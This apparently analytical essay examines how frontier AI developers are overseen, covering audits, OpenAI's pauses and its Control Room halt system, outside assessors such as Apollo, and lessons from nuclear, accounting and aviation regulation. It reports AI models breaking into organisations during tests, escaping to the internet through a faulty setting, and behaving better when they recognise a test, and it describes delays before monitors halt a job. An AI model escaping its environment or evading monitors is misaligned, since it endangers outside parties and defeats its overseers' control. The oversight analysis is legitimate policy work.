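Tests of a model give the most direct evidence of danger. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) separates checks on the model from checks on the systems around it, such as access controls, and on the company's governance. Findings about the model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways to draw out its abilities. Testing can also do harm. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude broke into three organisations during security tests after a testing partner, Irregular, mistakenly gave it a real internet connection, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après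 les piratages*.

Someone who steals a model's weights can keep copies for good, and the company may never notice, so enforcement has to depend on checking the company's precautions. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report from the research organisation RAND, studied seven American security regimes in industries that included nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The regimes worked less well if they lacked a capable institution, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance or effective penalties. Of four options for AI, Mitch and colleagues rate legally enforced standards, backed by inspections and government teams that try to break in, as the most secure but also the most burdensome for companies. Certification by an industry body would cost developers less, but it might need lenient standards to attract members. These ratings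 are judgements, though they fit a task in which theft is hard to detect and precautions are fairly easy to inspect.

Incident reporting depends on the developer noticing the incident. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that the Commission received reports but lacked an overall picture. It also reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. If monitors catch half of all incidents and the developer reports 80 percent of those, the regulator learns of 40 percent. A severe fine for concealment might raise that to 50 percent at most, and it could discourage the developer from looking harder.

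### How developers police themselves

An internal audit team checks a company's own controls and reports directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Such teams are standard in listed companies and financial firms. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers extended to company-wide governance or to compliance with safety frameworks. They see advantages in a chief audit executive on staff who brings in outside specialists. Employees can see secrets that the company would hesitate to show a contractor, and outsiders have less to fear from criticising the company.

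Boards usually leave detailed decisions to executives. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions. The committee can challenge a risky decision, but it probably relies on the same executives for much of its information.

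Fortune described a more unusual arrangement at Anthropic in October 2026, based on the company's filing to sell shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven founders holds one share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose this control once that company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although an amendment could change it.

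Because shareholders cannot vote directors out, this structure protects directors who delay a profitable release and, equally, those whom shareholders consider reckless. Outsiders can read the voting rules, and securities law penalises false statements in a share offering, but outsiders can't tell from the rules whether the trustees have ever opposed a release.

OpenAI's pauses are better evidence that self-governance can stop work. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company halted research jobs in which models could run code or use online tools. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for its answers) on its latest models intended for release. In August it was still holding back its largest planned run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 20 September another research model exploited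 a faulty network setting to reach the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.

An automated monitor caught the September escape, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In July, OpenAI had learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so its supervision seems to have improved, although one detected escape doesn't show how many others it missed. The company also lost time to the pauses, which makes them more convincing than a promise. But OpenAI decided what to stop and when it was safe to resume. Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic was safer or just less cautious.

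OpenAI now also asks its researchers for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI called these an aspiration and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

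The halt system, Control Room, works at the point where a model produces output. Each research job has an identification number, and the software checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to run. After a cancellation, output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request fails too.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something suspicious, and staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a model could keep working for about an hour after the finding. Monitors can now cancel a job directly, which should be faster. Even an hour would be much shorter than the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted two and a half days. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20 percent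 as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a company under pressure from rivals would have a good reason to cut it.

| Mechanism | Who decides | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The audit team and the board | Little, unless a regulator demands the results |
| Board safety committee | Directors | Its membership and formal duties, but seldom its arguments |
| Anthropic's trust and founders' vote | Trustees and founders | The voting rules, in the share filing |
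| OpenAI's pauses | Executives | Mostly the company's own account |
| Safety cases | Company reviewers | Any evidence the company shows to assessors or regulators |
| Halt system | Monitors and staff | Its published design, but an outsider would have to watch a test to confirm the speed |

### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced that four organisations would examine its work from inside. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR is to assess alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is to study the internal workings of models during training.

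Apollo Research has the most ambitious assignment. Its six staff have four months to judge whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. They are to test four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not trigger it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

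The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that partly protect Apollo's independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. However, if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm a statement.

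Within weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the arrangement. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised and had limited the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer, and that assessors could see the company's largest training run so far and ask for more. Neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale, a nonprofit that studied the terms, expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

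Such a report would still be useful if it explained which evidence was missing. The public argument is informative too, since an assessor afraid of losing its next contract would normally keep quiet. But Apollo can only complain about poor access, and nobody has the power to make OpenAI improve it.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and that December nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

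INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect each nuclear plant about every two years. The teams grade the plant, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. The public doesn't see the grades, but insurers take them into account. This informal enforcement is unusually strong because the people judging an executive's plant know how to run one.

It also depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses plants, stations its own inspectors at them and can close them. Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then pressed its criticisms on the owner's directors, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Because the regulator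 could close a plant, owners took a risk if they ignored INPO's opinion.

If the damages from an accident exceed the responsible plant's insurance, federal law also requires every operator to contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. Each operator therefore has a direct financial reason to worry about safety at the others' plants.

American nuclear plants have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the early 1980s. INPO, the industry's self-regulatory body, deserves some credit, but the government regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can separate the effects of the two. Together they can still miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, and neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

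### Auditors who face inspection themselves

Accountants also used to review one another, with much less success. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for non-audit work. Within weeks of the collapse, the rival firm Deloitte completed a favourable review of Andersen's work. The telecommunications company WorldCom then admitted a larger fraud, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002.

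The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the rest at least every three years. The Act also requires a committee of independent directors, rather than the company's managers, to appoint the auditor, although the company still pays.

Much of the punishment for poor auditing is damage to the audit firm's reputation. Inspectors publish the flaws they find in individual audits, but keep criticisms of a firm's general quality controls confidential for a year and publish them only if the firm fails to fix them. The inspectors have formal power to examine the firm's files, and the fear of publicity then gives the firm a reason to improve.

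Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, tested the effect of inspection on foreign auditors with clients on American stock exchanges. Some governments refused to let the American inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls, and doubts about whether clients would survive, more often than auditors the inspectors could not reach. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the result agrees with the experiment in Gujarat.

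Inspection has not made every audit reliable. In 2023, the board found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits it examined, though it deliberately selects risky ones. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. It would need the power to examine the developer's files as well as the auditor's to tell whether the auditor had overlooked something.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

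Before an airliner may carry passengers, regulators must certify its design and license its pilots. These formal checks come before any harm, but regulators cannot foresee every mistake. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

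The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

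Penalty and protection complement each other here. Suppose a pilot has flown at the wrong height, the FAA has a 10 percent chance of finding out, and a suspension would be a loss of 50 units to the pilot. With the waiver, a report that takes 1 unit of effort saves the pilot an expected loss of 5. Without the waiver, reporting would make discovery certain and raise the expected loss from 5 to 50. If there were no suspensions, the waiver would be worth nothing, and only conscientious pilots would report.

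AI developers have duties to report but little protection when they do. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, uses the company's own count of its losses of control. A reporting scheme like NASA's could protect prompt reports of near misses while leaving companies liable for actual harm. It would also have to protect individual engineers, who often know about a failure before their employer admits it.

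The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. The FAA had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work, and FAA officials did not fully understand a new flight-control system. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators will find it hard to avoid relying on a developer's experts when those experts know the most about the product, but somebody outside the company has to know enough to challenge them.

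### Europe's regulator and America's prosecutors

The European Union has come closest to giving frontier AI a regulator of this kind. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). They must document their safety tests and report serious incidents. Duties for model providers began in August 2025 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, until December 2027 or later.

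The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how a provider can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and is separate from the code on labelling AI-generated content. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers may sign the code or comply in another way. One commitment requires signatories to make somebody responsible for assessing how well the company manages severe risks, and to report the results to the board. The code thus uses law to strengthen self-governance, and lets each company choose an internal team or an outside firm for the assessment.

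By early December 2026, enforcement had not gone beyond questions. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November it asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and whether any had affected Europe. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

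The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research. Constantin reports that lawyers think it exempts testing from the law. But Bloomberg's sources suggest that an escape during internal research could show that a company failed to assess risk properly. If the exemption covers testing, the most dangerous period of a model's development, before its release, could fall outside Europe's main AI law.

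A spokesman for the European Commission said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports. A recall would hurt a developer's business, but it would not stop a training run in California. The AI Office also has limited means of checking what developers tell it. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Several organisations and researchers have asked European leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about, for example, how much computing power they used and how their models scored on tests.

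The United States has no federal licence for frontier models. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow the rules they write for themselves, and the White House accord relies on them to keep their promises. American officials therefore mostly act after an incident, while the EU's AI Office can demand documents or test a model before one occurs. The EU's maximum fines are also far larger.

Yet American law may apply to internal testing more easily than European law does. California's public nuisance claim over the Hugging Face attack does not depend on whether OpenAI had released the models. American and European rules may also strengthen each other. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is meant to satisfy both California's law and the European code. If European rules push a developer to write a more precise framework, California's attorney general has a clearer promise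 to enforce.

### How far the comparisons hold

| | Nuclear power | Listed companies' accounts | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Slow | Slow | Slow for aircraft designs | Fast |
| Number of firms | Dozens of operators | Thousands of companies, a few large auditors | Few aircraft makers, many airlines | A handful of developers |
| Maturity of measurement | High | High, with some judgement | High | Low |
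| Worst harm | A regional disaster | Large financial losses | Hundreds of deaths in a crash | Possibly global |

Frequent model releases are a problem for periodic inspection. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a developer could release six or seven between visits on INPO's two-year cycle. A yearly visit may be enough to check whether a safety committee has real authority, because such arrangements change slowly. Model tests would have to follow each release, and inspectors supervising training need continuous access to the logs.

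Frontier AI has few developers, so a regulator could station a team at every one of them, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants, for much less than it would cost to watch thousands of companies. But peer review is harder among a few fierce competitors. Nuclear operators traditionally served separate regions and lost little by sharing good practice, whereas an AI developer that let a rival's staff inspect its training methods could lose its lead.

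AI developers may also have less to fear from one another's accidents than nuclear operators do. Suppose a nuclear operator would lose 40 units from an accident at another plant, and a peer review cuts that plant's yearly risk by half a percentage point. The review is worth 0.2 units a year to the operator. Now suppose an AI developer would lose 40 units from stricter rules after a rival's accident but gain 50 from the rival's customers. It would be 10 units better off, so it has no financial reason to help prevent the accident. A regulator could change this by making clear that a serious failure at one developer would stop similar work at all of them.

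Measuring failure rates is the hardest practice to copy from other high-risk industries. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a model doing a million tasks a day could fail 1,000 times a day. Even this bound is too low if the tests differ from real use or the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Aircraft regulators expect catastrophic failures of a system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Test flights alone could not show this, so engineers calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts and the backups between them. An AI model has no comparable parts, so its safety case has to rely more on external restrictions, such as isolation from the internet, which outsiders can test separately.

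The larger the worst possible harm, the less a regulator can rely on learning from failure. After Enron, investors could sue to recover some of their money, and Congress could rewrite the rules before the next large fraud. The aviation industry learns from crashes as well as near misses, and each crash has a limited number of victims. If a frontier model could cause a far larger disaster, near misses may be the only failures anyone can safely learn from. In that case, the decision whether to pause needs an outside check before any disaster occurs, and whoever does the checking needs legal access to the evidence and authority over training runs as well as finished products.
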